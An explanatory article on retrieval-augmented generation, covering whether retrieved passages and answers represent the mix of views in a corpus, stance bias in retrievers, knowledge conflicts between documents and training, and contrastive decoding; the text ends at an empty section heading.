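# Retrieval-grounded generation and whether a model's stated views match its sources

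## How retrieval-grounded generation works and what it means to track a corpus

In retrieval-grounded generation, software responds to a question by searching a collection of documents and passing a few extracts to a language model, which writes an answer from them, usually with citations. Most papers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Companies use it to answer questions about their own files, and search engines use it to put a written answer above the links. Google's version, AI Overviews, reaches more than 2 billion users, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026).

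When someone asks how tall a mountain is, it is clear what a good answer looks like. But people also ask retrieval-grounded systems what residents think of a traffic scheme, or whether doctors favour a diet. On these questions the documents disagree, and an answer can misreport them even if every sentence in it is true.

### One question, step by step

Suppose a city charges drivers to enter its centre, and a system can search 100 documents about the charge, made up of news reports, letters, submissions to the council and a few studies. Everything the system can search is called the corpus. In this corpus, 60 documents favour the charge, 30 oppose it and 10 take no side. A resident asks the system, "What do people think of the congestion charge?"

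Before anyone asks a question, software cuts each document into passages, or chunks, and an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The resident's question becomes a vector in the same way. A component called the retriever then compares the question's vector with the stored ones and selects the few passages whose vectors are closest. Google describes this sequence in the current documentation for its File Search tool. The tool also returns the names of the files used in an answer.

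Commercial systems add more steps. OpenAI's *Assistants File Search*, the manual for a tool that the company scheduled for shutdown in August 2026, describes them in unusual detail. By default the tool cut files into chunks of 800 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), with 400 tokens of overlap between neighbours. It rewrote the user's question to suit a search, split complicated questions into several, ran a keyword search alongside the vector search, and reranked the results. It then passed at most 20 chunks to the model. A newly created store could hold up to 100 million files, so nearly all of a large corpus was left out.

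The system places the surviving passages in the context, which is the text the model receives when it answers. The language model, called the generator, then writes the answer token by token and attaches citations. It also draws on trained-in knowledge, which it learned in training and can produce without any document. Papers call this parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters, its adjustable numbers. Researchers call it a knowledge conflict when the context contradicts trained-in knowledge or when the retrieved documents contradict each other.

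Now suppose the retriever returns five passages, each from a different document. Four favour the charge, and the fifth is neutral, listing only the hours and prices. The model answers that traffic in the centre has fallen, buses run faster, the revenue pays for new crossings, and the sources that take a position agree that the city should keep the charge. Anyone who follows the citations will find support for every claim, including the last, but the answer leaves out the 30 documents that oppose the charge.

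This could happen by chance alone. A retriever that drew five of the 100 documents at random would miss every opposing document about 16% of the time. Real retrievers rank documents by closeness to the question, which can raise or lower that chance because closeness doesn't measure how many documents hold each view.

The name and the basic design go back to Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Earlier systems had already joined retrieval to language models, mostly to extract short answers; Lewis and colleagues turned the combination into a general recipe for writing text. They split a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words and connected a retriever to BART, a generator with 400 million parameters. In one version of their system, the generator took in a single passage at a time and the system averaged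 over the results:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

Here x is the question, y is a possible answer, and z runs over the top five or ten passages. The retriever gives each passage a weight, p(z | x), which grows with the match between the question and passage vectors. p(y | x, z) is the probability that the generator produces the answer after receiving that passage. Anyone could therefore look up the retriever's weight on each passage. When a system puts 20 chunks into one context, the generator weighs them internally, and nobody can look up the weights directly.

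### What "faithful" can mean

Researchers often ask whether an answer is "faithful" to its sources, but the word covers at least three different properties. The congestion-charge answer has one of them, lacks another, and may or may not have the third.

Of these properties, the generated text has only support. A statement has support if the source text states or implies it, and the retrieved passages do so for each sentence.

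Representativeness is how closely the mix of views in the retrieved passages or the answer matches the mix in the corpus. The corpus is 60% for, 30% against and 10% neutral, but the passages are 80% for, 0% against and 20% neutral, so they are not representative.

An answer depends on a document if removing or altering the document would change the answer. Dependence is the property that readers can't judge from the text alone. The passage about buses may have produced the sentence about buses, or the generator may have been going to write that sentence anyway, because its training data contained many similar claims about other cities, and only added the citation afterwards. To find out, someone has to remove the passage and ask the question again.

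Papers use "faithfulness" to mean different things, so a percentage for it means little until the reader knows which definition it measures. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of question-answering agents for companies, uses the word for whether the available evidence supports the model's claims. *When Context Misleads* (2026) uses it for following the context strictly, even where the model's trained-in knowledge would supply the true answer. Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions*, use the related word "fidelity" for whether the answer preserves the mix of opinions in the sources. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect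 on it.

Wallat and colleagues use an example to show why dependence needs its own name. Asked for the capital of Germany, a model answers Berlin and cites a document that supports the answer. It may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced the answer from training and then found a document to match, which they call post-rationalization. The output is the same either way. Only a mistake would reveal the second process, such as citing a document that mentions Berlin's nightlife but not capitals.

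Both processes appeared in the original RAG experiments. Lewis and colleagues asked their system who held 82 political offices that had changed hands between 2016 and 2018, once with a 2016 copy of Wikipedia and once with a 2018 copy. The system named about 70% of the leaders correctly when the copy matched the year, and 12% or 4% when it didn't. The answers plainly depended on the corpus. But on a standard set of search questions, the same kind of system answered correctly in 11.8% of cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer, so it must have pieced those answers together from clues or drawn on training. BART, the generator in these experiments, was tiny by 2026 standards, and a current generator can supply far more without any document.

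Training a model to cite does not settle whether its claims come from its sources, either. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) introduced GopherCite, an early system that wrote a claim followed by a word-for-word quote from a web page. They trained it by rewarding claims that the quote supported, but stated that the method did not guarantee that the quote was the reason for the claim.

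Whether an answer is true is separate from whether its sources support it, whether it depends on them, and whether it represents them fairly. GopherCite's builders tested it on questions designed to trip models up and concluded that "not all claims supported by evidence are true", though they blurred the distinction a little by telling raters to mark an answer as unsupported if they knew it was false. Another example comes from a New York Times report that also ran as the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* in 2026. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a blog post claiming he had won a hot-dog-eating championship that never took place. A day later Google ranked him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists and cited his victory. This false answer was supported by the post and must have depended on it, because no training data could have described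 an invented contest. It was probably also representative, since the web presumably held no rival account.

The reverse also happens, and more often. The same report describes a test by the AI startup Oumi, which ran 4,326 Google searches in February 2026. AI Overviews answered 91% correctly, but in 56% of the correct cases the linked pages did not fully support what the overview said. Oumi puts the share that was both correct and fully supported at 39%. The two measures are not quite comparable, because Oumi graded correctness only on the question asked but graded support on every claim in the overview, including those that went beyond the question. Google objected that the question set contains errors and does not resemble what people search for.

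### Why opinions are harder to check than facts

Agrawal and colleagues contrast asking for the corporate tax rate in the United States with asking what small business owners think of current tax policy. More documents about the rate should converge on one number, while more documents about the owners' views would describe their disagreement better without resolving it. The second question has no single right answer to grade against, so a correct reply may have to report a distribution of views, for instance that most of the documents favour a congestion charge while about a third oppose it. Of the 36 benchmarks that Agrawal and colleagues surveyed, only one tests whether a system can assemble such a distribution.

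A system also has to identify which kind of question it faces. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, collected 458 queries with real search results and had experts label how the results disagreed. If old and new pages give different counts of known exoplanets, the system should use the recent page. If pages disagree about whether unlimited vacation time is good for employees, the system should describe the debate neutrally, without taking a side. To decide whether opinions really conflicted, the researchers asked whether one person could reasonably agree with all the sources at once.

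For the best model tested, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the search results supported 96.2% of the factual content in its answers across all the queries. But on the conflicting-opinion questions, it responded in the expected way only 36.2% of the time. When it failed, it typically gave a single viewpoint, or several with a strong tilt towards one. The congestion-charge answer had the same problem, but these answers came from real searches. Newer models may do better on such questions, but a high support score would not be evidence that they do.

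Researchers disagree about the right mix of views. Agrawal and colleagues want views represented in proportion to how common they are in the corpus. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, propose a filter that gives the generator two supporting passages, two opposing and one neutral, regardless of the mix in the corpus. Under that rule, the 30 opponents of the congestion charge would get as much room as the 60 supporters. Equal room stops whoever writes the most documents from deciding the answer, but it also overrepresents fringe positions. Representativeness, as defined above, is measured against the corpus, without assuming that the corpus itself is balanced. Half the favourable documents could come from a single campaign. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that a corpus can be a biased sample of the people whose views it is supposed to contain.

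Checkers usually verify an answer's facts by breaking it into atomic facts, short statements that each make one checkable claim. "The charge began in 2023 and cut traffic by a fifth" contains two. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* reports an audit that split overviews into 98,020 such claims. The technique is good at catching invented claims, but it would miss what the congestion-charge answer leaves out, because an omission gives checkers no statement to check.

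Opinions need a different label, called stance, which records whether a text is for, against or neutral on a given question. The question has to be specified because a letter can favour cleaner air and still oppose the charge. Yang and colleagues score an answer +1 if it is for, 0 if neutral and −1 if against, then average over many questions. They leave out refusals, because counting them as 0 would make a system look more neutral than it is. When documents are scored the same way, the congestion-charge corpus averages +0.3 and the five retrieved passages average +0.8. The answer's stated view is the position it expresses on the contested question, regardless of whom it credits with that position, and here it scores +1. An average can also hide disagreement, since a corpus split evenly for and against scores 0, the same as one in which every document is neutral.

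Because tens of thousands of claims or answers are too many to label by hand, most of the studies use a judge model, a language model that labels or scores another model's output, and check it against people on a small sample. The judge that Cattan and colleagues used to decide whether an answer handled a conflict properly reached 89% accuracy against human labels on 100 examples. Oumi checked its support judge by hand on only 25 accurate overviews and reported no false positives and about 3% false negatives. Errors of that size matter less for an average over thousands of answers than for a single judgment, provided they don't all lean the same way. Errors in labelling stance might, since a judge biased towards a policy could label a favourable text as neutral. Yang and colleagues used a judge from a different model family than the generator they tested, which makes a shared bias less likely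 but doesn't rule it out.

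## Whether the retrieved passages represent the corpus

None of the five passages retrieved about the congestion charge came from the 30 opposing documents. That could happen by chance even if the retriever ignored stance, and tests suggest that real retrievers take very little account of it. Their results are still skewed, usually towards supporting the position stated in the query.

### Why similarity misses stance

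Most retrievers score a passage by the cosine of the angle between its vector d and the question's vector q:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The score is close to 1 when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. "The charge has cut traffic" and "The charge has not cut traffic" share a topic and almost all their words, so their vectors tend to lie close together, and they will get similar scores for a question about traffic. This works for finding relevant pages, but the ranking doesn't account for how many passages from each side are already on the list.

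A query that asks for arguments on one side of a claim often retrieves arguments on the other side too. In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) put instructions such as "Find statements rejecting" in front of a claim. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the best of the three embedding models they tried, 39.7% of the retrieved arguments were on the right topic but the wrong side. Deleting the stance word from the query changed its similarity to those wrong-side arguments by only 0.036 on average. A re-ranker, a slower model that processes the query and each passage together, reduced this share only slightly, to 38.5%.

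Extra training on arguments that shared a topic but took opposite sides reduced the error to 2%, but the model then returned more arguments with the right stance on the wrong topic (12.9% instead of 5.6% on another test set). So embeddings can represent stance, but the usual training doesn't make them do it reliably. Even a retriever with this extra training would need someone to specify a side, which a resident who asks "What do people think?" hasn't done.

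### Which side comes back

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Relevance*, built a benchmark called PIR from six existing datasets, with 7,494 queries in all. In one of its tasks, the retriever searches 2,773 short claims, with equal numbers supporting and opposing. The researchers gave it a position, such as "It should be allowed to have military recruitment in schools", without indicating which side they wanted. When retrieval succeeded, the result supported the position 58.5% of the time, averaged over six retrievers that ranged from 55.5% to 66.1%. (The two shares printed for one retriever add up to 107.5%, so at least one is wrong, but using the other would only lower the average to about 57%.)

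Agrawal and colleagues describe the 58.5% figure as a systematic bias towards supporting stances. But it comes from that one task, where the queries stated the position affirmatively, so some of the bias may simply come from matching passages to the query's wording.

Chen and Choi (2024), in *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives*, searched Wikipedia with a statement supporting one side of a debate and then with a statement opposing it. With every retriever they tested on Wikipedia, the results shifted towards whichever side the query supported.

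The main experiment used BERDS, a benchmark of 3,208 contested questions, such as whether ChatGPT will do more harm than good, with an average of 2.3 views per question. A retriever succeeds on a question only if its top five passages cover all of the views. The best combination, a large embedding model searching a web snapshot of 906 million passages, succeeded on 39.5% of questions. The same model succeeded on 17.9% when searching Wikipedia. The widely quoted "about 40%" refers to the best combination and isn't typical.

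Chen and Choi also checked whether the missing views were in the corpus. They pooled the top 100 passages from several retrievers and found every view for 89% of questions on the web snapshot, but only 63% on Wikipedia. This suggests that the main problem on the web was selection, while Wikipedia often lacked the material. The 89% is probably somewhat too high, because a judge model decided whether each passage contained a view, and with hundreds of passages per pool it had many chances to find one by mistake. The judge matched human labels 87.6% of the time, about as often as a second person did. According to *MULTI3IR* (2026), a newer benchmark that reuses one of the three parts of BERDS, only that part has labels on the documents themselves.

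A set of retrieved passages can also cover every view without representing the corpus. Four passages for the congestion charge and one against would cover both views, even if most of the corpus were against it.

Newer retrievers still favor articles that match a query's political lean, but the effect is small when the corpus is balanced. Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, assembled about 17,000 news articles, with equal numbers from left- and right-leaning outlets for each story. They used a language model to write 3,723 pairs of queries, each pair about the same aspect of the same story, with one query phrased as a left-leaning person might ask it and the other as a right-leaning person might. For each query, they subtracted the left-leaning share of the top ten articles from the right-leaning share. All six retrievers scored higher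 on this measure for the right-leaning queries than for the left-leaning ones, by 0.023 to 0.045. Replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one changes the measure by 0.2, so the largest gap amounts to one such replacement in every four or five searches. Real questions from Reddit gave gaps of up to 0.062.

Knowledge from pretraining can bias retrieval too, because most embedding models start out as language models. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, compared pairs of one-sentence passages that were identical except for the answer. The more strongly the underlying model favoured one answer, the more the retriever tended to favour the passage containing it, with correlations from 0.21 to 0.52 across eight retrievers. They saw the same preference on questions with several valid answers. All the questions were factual, so it is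 a guess, though a reasonable one, that well-known opinions get a similar advantage over obscure ones.

### Why diversity re-ranking doesn't fix it

Engineers have long had a remedy for repetitive search results. Maximal marginal relevance, or MMR, which Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein introduced in 1998, picks passages one at a time and penalises each candidate for resembling those already picked. The next pick is the passage D with the highest value of

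λ · Sim₁(D, Q) − (1 − λ) · max Sim₂(D, D′)

Sim₁ is the passage's similarity to the query Q. The maximum is taken over the passages D′ already picked, so the penalty depends on the closest match among them. λ ranges from 0 to 1 and sets the balance between similarity to the query and the penalty, which disappears at λ = 1.

Suppose the first pick is a letter saying that the congestion charge has made buses faster. One remaining candidate is a letter saying that it has made buses slower, with a similarity of 0.8 to the question and 0.9 to the first letter. Another is a letter praising the new crossings that the charge pays for, with similarities of 0.7 and 0.5. With λ at 0.5, the opposing letter scores 0.40 − 0.45 = −0.05 and the crossings letter scores 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10. MMR picks the crossings letter, so the context now has two favourable letters on different subjects. I made up these similarities,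 but Agrawal and colleagues make the general point that opposing opinions often share vocabulary, so MMR penalises retrieving both.

The measured results are more mixed than that argument implies. Chen and Choi tried MMR in eight combinations of retriever and corpus. It improved coverage of views in four, with the best result rising from 30.6% to 33.6% of questions, but it lowered the share of passages containing any relevant view in all eight. Different wording does sometimes go with a different opinion. MMR can also discard useful evidence on factual questions. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), it cut recall, the share of the needed evidence that the system found, from 0.887 to 0.775 because it treated complementary passages as repeats.

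Chen and Choi got slightly better results with a method that exploits the retriever's tendency to follow the query. They had GPT-4 write out several possible views and searched for each one separately. This improved coverage in six of the eight combinations, but the best result was only 33.7%. The method can only search for views that the language model generates, and, like MMR, it has no target for how many passages each view should get.

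### What the right mix would be

Agrawal and colleagues derive a target from a distinction in statistics. Uncertainty is epistemic if more evidence would remove it and aleatoric if it reflects real variation. Let θ stand for whatever the question asks about and D for the corpus. As the corpus grows, they argue, what a system should believe about θ behaves differently in the two cases:

Factual question: P(θ | D) → δ(θ − θ*)

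Opinion question: P(θ | D) → P_pop(θ)

Retrieval for facts should reduce uncertainty, because all the probability ends up on the one true value, θ*. Retrieval for opinions should preserve uncertainty, because the probability ends up matching the distribution of views in the population, P_pop.

Entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty, falls at each step in the congestion-charge example. It is about 1.30 bits for the corpus, 0.72 bits for the five passages, and zero for an answer that expresses a single view. That decrease would be progress if the system were built to settle questions.

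More entropy isn't always better. An even three-way split has 1.58 bits of entropy, but it would make residents look more divided than the corpus does. One of the paper's formulas combines a reward for entropy with a penalty for straying from the population's views. Taken literally, it would push answers towards an even split. Like a fixed quota for each side, that conflicts with the paper's aim of proportional representation.

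The distinction can be hard to apply. The question of whether the charge cut traffic has a factual answer even if residents disagree, so a system that preserved their disagreement would be answering the wrong question. In an example Agrawal and colleagues give from online selling, a search for parcel shipping rates may return both the official price list and a seller's complaint about the latest increase. They also accept that opinion questions involve some epistemic uncertainty, since someone who has read five letters doesn't know what the other 95 documents say.

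A good language model can't fully correct for unbalanced retrieval when it writes the answer. It may have learned the usual arguments against congestion charges in training, so Agrawal and colleagues go too far in saying that it "can only reason over what it receives". But it can't learn from training how many people in this particular city hold those views.

### Measuring the distance

To say how far the passages are from the corpus, Agrawal and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance. Picture each set of documents as piles of sand along a line, with one pile for each stance. The distance is the least work needed to reshape one set of piles into the other, where work means the amount of sand multiplied by how far it moves. On a single scale with evenly spaced positions, the calculation is short:

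W₁(P, Q) = Σ |F_P(s) − F_Q(s)| · Δs

F_P(s) is the share of documents in P with a stance of s or lower, and F_Q(s) is the same share for Q. Δs is the spacing between adjacent stances, which is 1 for stances of −1, 0 and +1. The 100-document corpus and the five passages compare as follows.

| Stance | Corpus share | Passage share | Corpus running total | Passage running total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
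| −1 (against) | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0 (neutral) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| +1 (for) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The gaps add up to 0.5, where the worst possible value is 2. Equivalently, 0.1 of the sand moves one step from "against" to "neutral" and 0.2 moves two steps from "against" to "for", which gives 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5.

The average stances also differ by 0.5, but only because all the shifts in stance were in the same direction. A corpus evenly split between support and opposition has the same average as a set of neutral passages, but the distance between them is 1. The distance also reflects the order of the stances, so replacing an opposing document with a supporting one counts as twice as large a change as replacing it with a neutral one. Many other measures treat the three stances as unrelated categories.

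Because the sample is small, even the best possible five passages here would be 0.1 from the corpus, and five documents drawn at random would average about 0.33. The retriever's 0.5 is worse than a typical random draw, but not by a huge margin.

### Retrieving to match the corpus

Agrawal and colleagues at Amazon tested Opinion-Aware RAG, or O-RAG. Before indexing, a language model identifies each topic in a document, the opinion expressed about it, and the kind of author expressing it. The system creates one version of the document per topic, adds these labels to the text, and then searches as usual. The researchers compared it with ordinary retrieval on 105 questions, 48 about seller forums and 57 about reviews of three hotels. They scored opinions from −30 (strongly negative) to +30 (strongly positive).

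With 20 retrieved passages, O-RAG cut the distance to the corpus by 18% on the forums, from 8.87 to 7.24, and by 24%, 40% and 48% on the hotels. The paper reports statistical significance for the forum result at 10, 40 and 60 passages but not at 20. The researchers picked topics on which opinion was divided, and they acknowledge that this may overstate the gains.

In a blind comparison, five annotators preferred the O-RAG answers in 79.2% of 48 pairs, all from the forums. The annotators were colleagues of the researchers and were told to choose the answer that better reflected "a diverse and holistic range of opinions". This doesn't measure whether an answer matches the proportions of opinions in the corpus, and an answer could win by exaggerating a disagreement.

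O-RAG's results covered fewer kinds of sellers than the ordinary system's. The share of seller revenue bands represented fell from 78.3% to 68.1%, and coverage of new and experienced sellers fell from 81.2% to 75.6%. Both measures rose among passages that mentioned the topic of the question, so much of the ordinary system's breadth came from sellers who were talking about something else. Even with O-RAG, only 35.4% of the passages mentioned the topic, up from 24.8%.

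It's also unclear how much the opinion labels contributed. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the labelling, splitting the documents without adding labels produced a wider spread of sentiment than the full system (13.1 against 11.56, compared with 9.12 for ordinary retrieval). With Mistral Large, the full system did better.

*WARP* (Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to O-RAG by some of the same researchers, selects passages to match the corpus distribution directly, which O-RAG does not do. The simplest version takes the candidates that mention the topic and repeatedly adds whichever one brings the selection closest to the corpus. Using the version that suited each collection, the researchers cut the distance by 43% on seller forums, 80% on hotel reviews and 69% on car reviews.

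They also tested MMR the same way. On the forums, it barely changed the distance, from 10.33 to 10.31. On hotels, the distance improved from 13.60 to 8.67, but the share of retrieved passages about the right topic dropped from 40.1% to 14.2%.

These studies use a language model's labels both to define the target and to measure success, which could make the results look better than they are. Thakur and colleagues checked this on the hotel reviews using guests' star ratings. The distance to a target built from those ratings still fell by at least 47%. The effect on written answers was smaller. With five passages per answer, a panel of five judge models called 97 of 156 comparisons a tie, preferring the answers from the simplest version in 51 and those from ordinary retrieval in 8.

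### When the corpus isn't the public

The discussion so far treats the corpus as the standard a summary should match. Agrawal and colleagues' second limit, in which a growing corpus converges on the population's views, holds only if the documents are roughly a random sample of those views. Thakur and colleagues point out that reviews are not such a sample, because people with strong feelings write more of them and some groups never write any. A summary that matches such a corpus can "lend false authority" to it.

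The congestion-charge corpus has 60 documents for the charge and 30 against. If supporters were twice as likely to write in as opponents, those counts would reflect an evenly split city. Collecting ten times as many documents in the same way would make the estimate more precise but leave it just as biased. The system in *WARP* can take its target from a survey instead, but this requires running one.

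An audit of search engines gives a rough idea of how much skew comes from the corpus and how much from the selection. For *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) ran automated browsers in five European countries and 15 US counties in the week before two elections in 2024. They sent neutral queries such as "european parliament parties" to Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo and collected 4,358 first pages of results. They then counted the parties and politicians named in the headlines and web addresses. They also gathered 205 answers from ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot.

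Before the European election, the radical right's share of Google's political mentions was 30 percentage points above its share in the polls and 17 points above its share of mentions in popular news outlets. Its share in those outlets was therefore about 13 points above the polls. If news coverage fairly represents the material available to Google, a bit less than half of the skew was already in that material and the rest arose in the selection. That assumption is questionable because Google indexes far more than popular news outlets.

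In the United States, the search engines mentioned the two parties about equally often, but 83% of the issues in Google's results mattered more to Republican voters. Excluding the economy, the share was 62%. The issues in the other three engines' results were more balanced.

The audit counted mentions without judging their tone, so a headline warning about a radical-right party counted the same as one praising it. Damião and colleagues argue that visibility can win votes either way, but their counts don't measure whether the results favoured a party's views.

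In a test without web access, ChatGPT also mentioned Europe's radical right more than the polls would justify, though not more than the news did. This kind of skew can therefore come from training, without any retrieval.

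## How a model weighs documents against each other and against its training

The generator doesn't necessarily follow the retrieved passages when it writes an answer. Suppose all five passages about the congestion charge came from opponents, but the generator's training data contained thousands of articles in favour of such charges. The answer could follow the passages, the training data, or a mix of the two. Most experiments on this use facts, because a researcher can change a fact in a passage and then tell from the answer whether the model used the passage or its training. Only a few use contested questions, where the documents also disagree with each other.

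### When documents contradict training

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, introduced a method that many later studies use. They started with questions that a model answered correctly from a passage, then replaced the answer in the passage with another name, date or number. In one example, the United States declares war on Taiwan in 1917 instead of Germany. A model that follows the passage should now answer "Taiwan", so "Germany" shows that it is relying on its training. They summarised the results as a memorisation ratio:

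M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of questions on which the model gives the original answer, and p_s is the share on which it gives the substitute. The ratio ignores every other answer. Their main model, Google's T5, rarely gave the substitute more than half the time and often gave an answer that matched neither source.

On questions like those in its training, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the model grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. It also rose when the researchers trained the model with a worse retriever, presumably because the passages it retrieved were so often useless. Adding altered passages to the training data cut the ratio from 27.1% to 1.9% on new questions with familiar answers, and raised accuracy on unaltered questions with unfamiliar answers by 7.1 points. So training can largely determine whether a model follows its context.

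Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, ran a similar test on 31 models, from GPT-2 to the newer Qwen3 and Ministral-3. A typical prompt stated that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital of Poland. Larger models again gave the answer from training more often, with a correlation of 0.53 between size and reliance on training. The researchers also checked whether small models followed the false statement only because they had never learned the true one. This was often the case for questions about who wrote a book. But models with at least 1.4 billion parameters knew most of the capitals, so those prompts did contradict what the models had learned.

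Other factors had large but much less consistent effects. Post-training, which turns a raw language model into an assistant, cut reliance on trained-in answers by 12.7 points in Qwen3 but raised it by 20.9 points in the "Instruct" version of Ministral-3. In Qwen3-14B, rephrasing the question changed the share of trained-in answers by as much as 95 points (the paper's abstract gives a maximum of 80).

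A fluent paragraph elaborating the false claim made the false answer more likely in all 31 models. The paragraph's content may not explain the whole effect. Inserting unrelated prose about plant cells between the false claim and the question raised the rate at which one older model, Pythia-2.8B, followed the claim from 29% to 93%. The same filler reduced reliance on the claim in several newer models, by up to 38.8 points. A result from one prompt may therefore not hold for another, and no single number can describe how far a given model follows its documents.

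### What happens inside the model

Some researchers have looked for the components that settle these conflicts. Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to the current one. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) traced conflicts to two kinds of head in the later layers: "memory heads", which promote what the model learned in training, and "context heads", which promote what the documents say. If each head always promoted the same source, an engineer could make a model follow its documents by switching off the memory heads. The paper reported that pruning heads could shift a model toward either source, and that the method generalised across models and question formats.

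Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that the role of an attention head can change with the prompt. They first gave Gemma-2b, a small Google model, a single false sentence about a capital city and looked for the heads whose removal most increased the probability of the false answer. When they replaced the sentence with a coherent paragraph making the same false claim, the effect reversed for two of the top four heads. Removing one of these two raised the probability of the false answer by 0.13 in the first test and lowered it by 0.17 in the second.

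Removing more heads didn't always have a larger effect. When the model was given a coherent false paragraph, removing the most useful head raised the probability of the trained-in answer from 0.03 to 0.12. Removing the best three raised it to 0.24, but removing the best ten raised it to only 0.14. Li and colleagues attribute this to each head's dependence on what the earlier layers pass to it.

A simpler form of control seems to transfer between tasks. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, recorded a model's internal activations on plain questions and on the same questions preceded by a false passage. They averaged each set of activations and subtracted one average from the other to get a vector. Adding this vector at one layer pushes the model towards its trained-in answer, and subtracting it pushes the model towards the passage. With Llama-3.1-8B, a vector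 from one dataset raised the share of trained-in answers from 15.8% to 83.9% on a second dataset, but only from 35.7% to 38.9% on a third.

This result is compatible with the evidence on heads, because the vector acts on the combined output of many components and can work even if individual heads change roles. Lou and colleagues describe it as a useful control rather than a complete explanation. Their main tests used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and mostly checked which of two short answers appeared, so they show little about how the vector would affect a summary of a debate.

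### Contrastive decoding

Another way to make a model follow its documents is to change how it picks each word. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that receives a document listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, and still answers that Argentina has won twice. The paper's remedy, a form of contrastive decoding, runs the model on the question with and without the document, then boosts the words that the document made more likely.

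A model gives every candidate for the next word a raw score, called a logit, and a function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. (Strictly, the candidates are tokens.) Contrastive decoding replaces each logit with

(1 + a) × logit with context − a × logit without context

where a sets the strength of the correction. At a = 0 the model works as usual.

Suppose the next word in an answer about the congestion charge could be "oppose" or "support". "Oppose" has a logit of 2.0 with the retrieved passages and 0.5 without them. "Support" has 2.2 with the passages and 3.0 without. Ordinary decoding favours "support", because 2.2 is more than 2.0. With a = 1, the scores become:

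oppose: 2 × 2.0 − 0.5 = 3.5

support: 2 × 2.2 − 3.0 = 1.4

The correction reverses the choice. If these are the only two candidates, "support" has a probability of 92% without the passages, 55% with them and 11% after the correction. The passages shifted the balance by 2.3 logits towards "oppose", and the correction applies the same shift again. Any a above about 0.09 would have changed the answer.

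Engineers often want to exaggerate a document's effect when the answer is a fact stated in a single passage, but doing so for opinions can create a new error. If the five passages were almost evenly divided, 55% might have been a fair reading of them, yet the corrected model would still output "oppose". This is because the correction depends on how much the passages changed the model's prediction, and a balanced set of passages will change it a lot if the training was one-sided.

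Shi and colleagues used contrastive decoding to raise LLaMA-30B's accuracy from 9.6% to 37.7% on passages with a substituted answer, counting the substitute as correct. FLAN-T5, which already followed passages well, improved from 73.0% to 77.1% on the same passages but dropped from 85.5% to 82.5% on unaltered ones. Later tests have been less consistent. In *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), contrastive decoding with Llama-3.1-8B reduced exact matches from 49.0% to 38.1% on one set of questions with altered passages.

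One likely problem is that a fixed a applies the same correction to every word, including words on which the documents and the training agree. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *FIDES*, set a separately for each word, using three signs of conflict. The first is how much the document changes the probabilities of the next word. Another is how much it changes the model's internal activations. The third is how much the prediction changes between the middle and last layers when the model has the document. Each word then gets

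a = max(0.1, 1.5 × (0.5 × Opposition + 0.3 × Shift + 0.2 × Noise))

where the three names stand for the three signs, in that order. The minimum of 0.1 means that every word gets some correction. In a test with Llama 3 8B, a averaged 0.84 on the words of the answer and 0.25 on function words such as "the" and "of".

On substituted passages, the same model followed the passage 70.2% of the time with ordinary decoding, 81.6% with a fixed a, and 88.2% with FIDES. Over the whole test, which included questions without the passage, exact matches fell from 34.5% to 30.3% with the fixed a but rose to 43.4% with FIDES. FIDES had the highest rate of following the passage in all 18 combinations of model and dataset. When half the retrieved documents were irrelevant, accuracy fell by 5.7 points with FIDES and 14.1 points with the fixed a.

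Yu and colleagues evaluated FIDES on English questions with one document and one altered name or number. These tests don't show whether FIDES would treat a word like "most" or "some" as conflicted, though that may be the important word in a summary of opinions. Every version also needs a second pass through the model and access to its logits, so someone using a commercial chatbot can't apply it. Researchers are still revising the method, and *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026) proposed another variant in November.

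### The cost of suppressing trained-in knowledge

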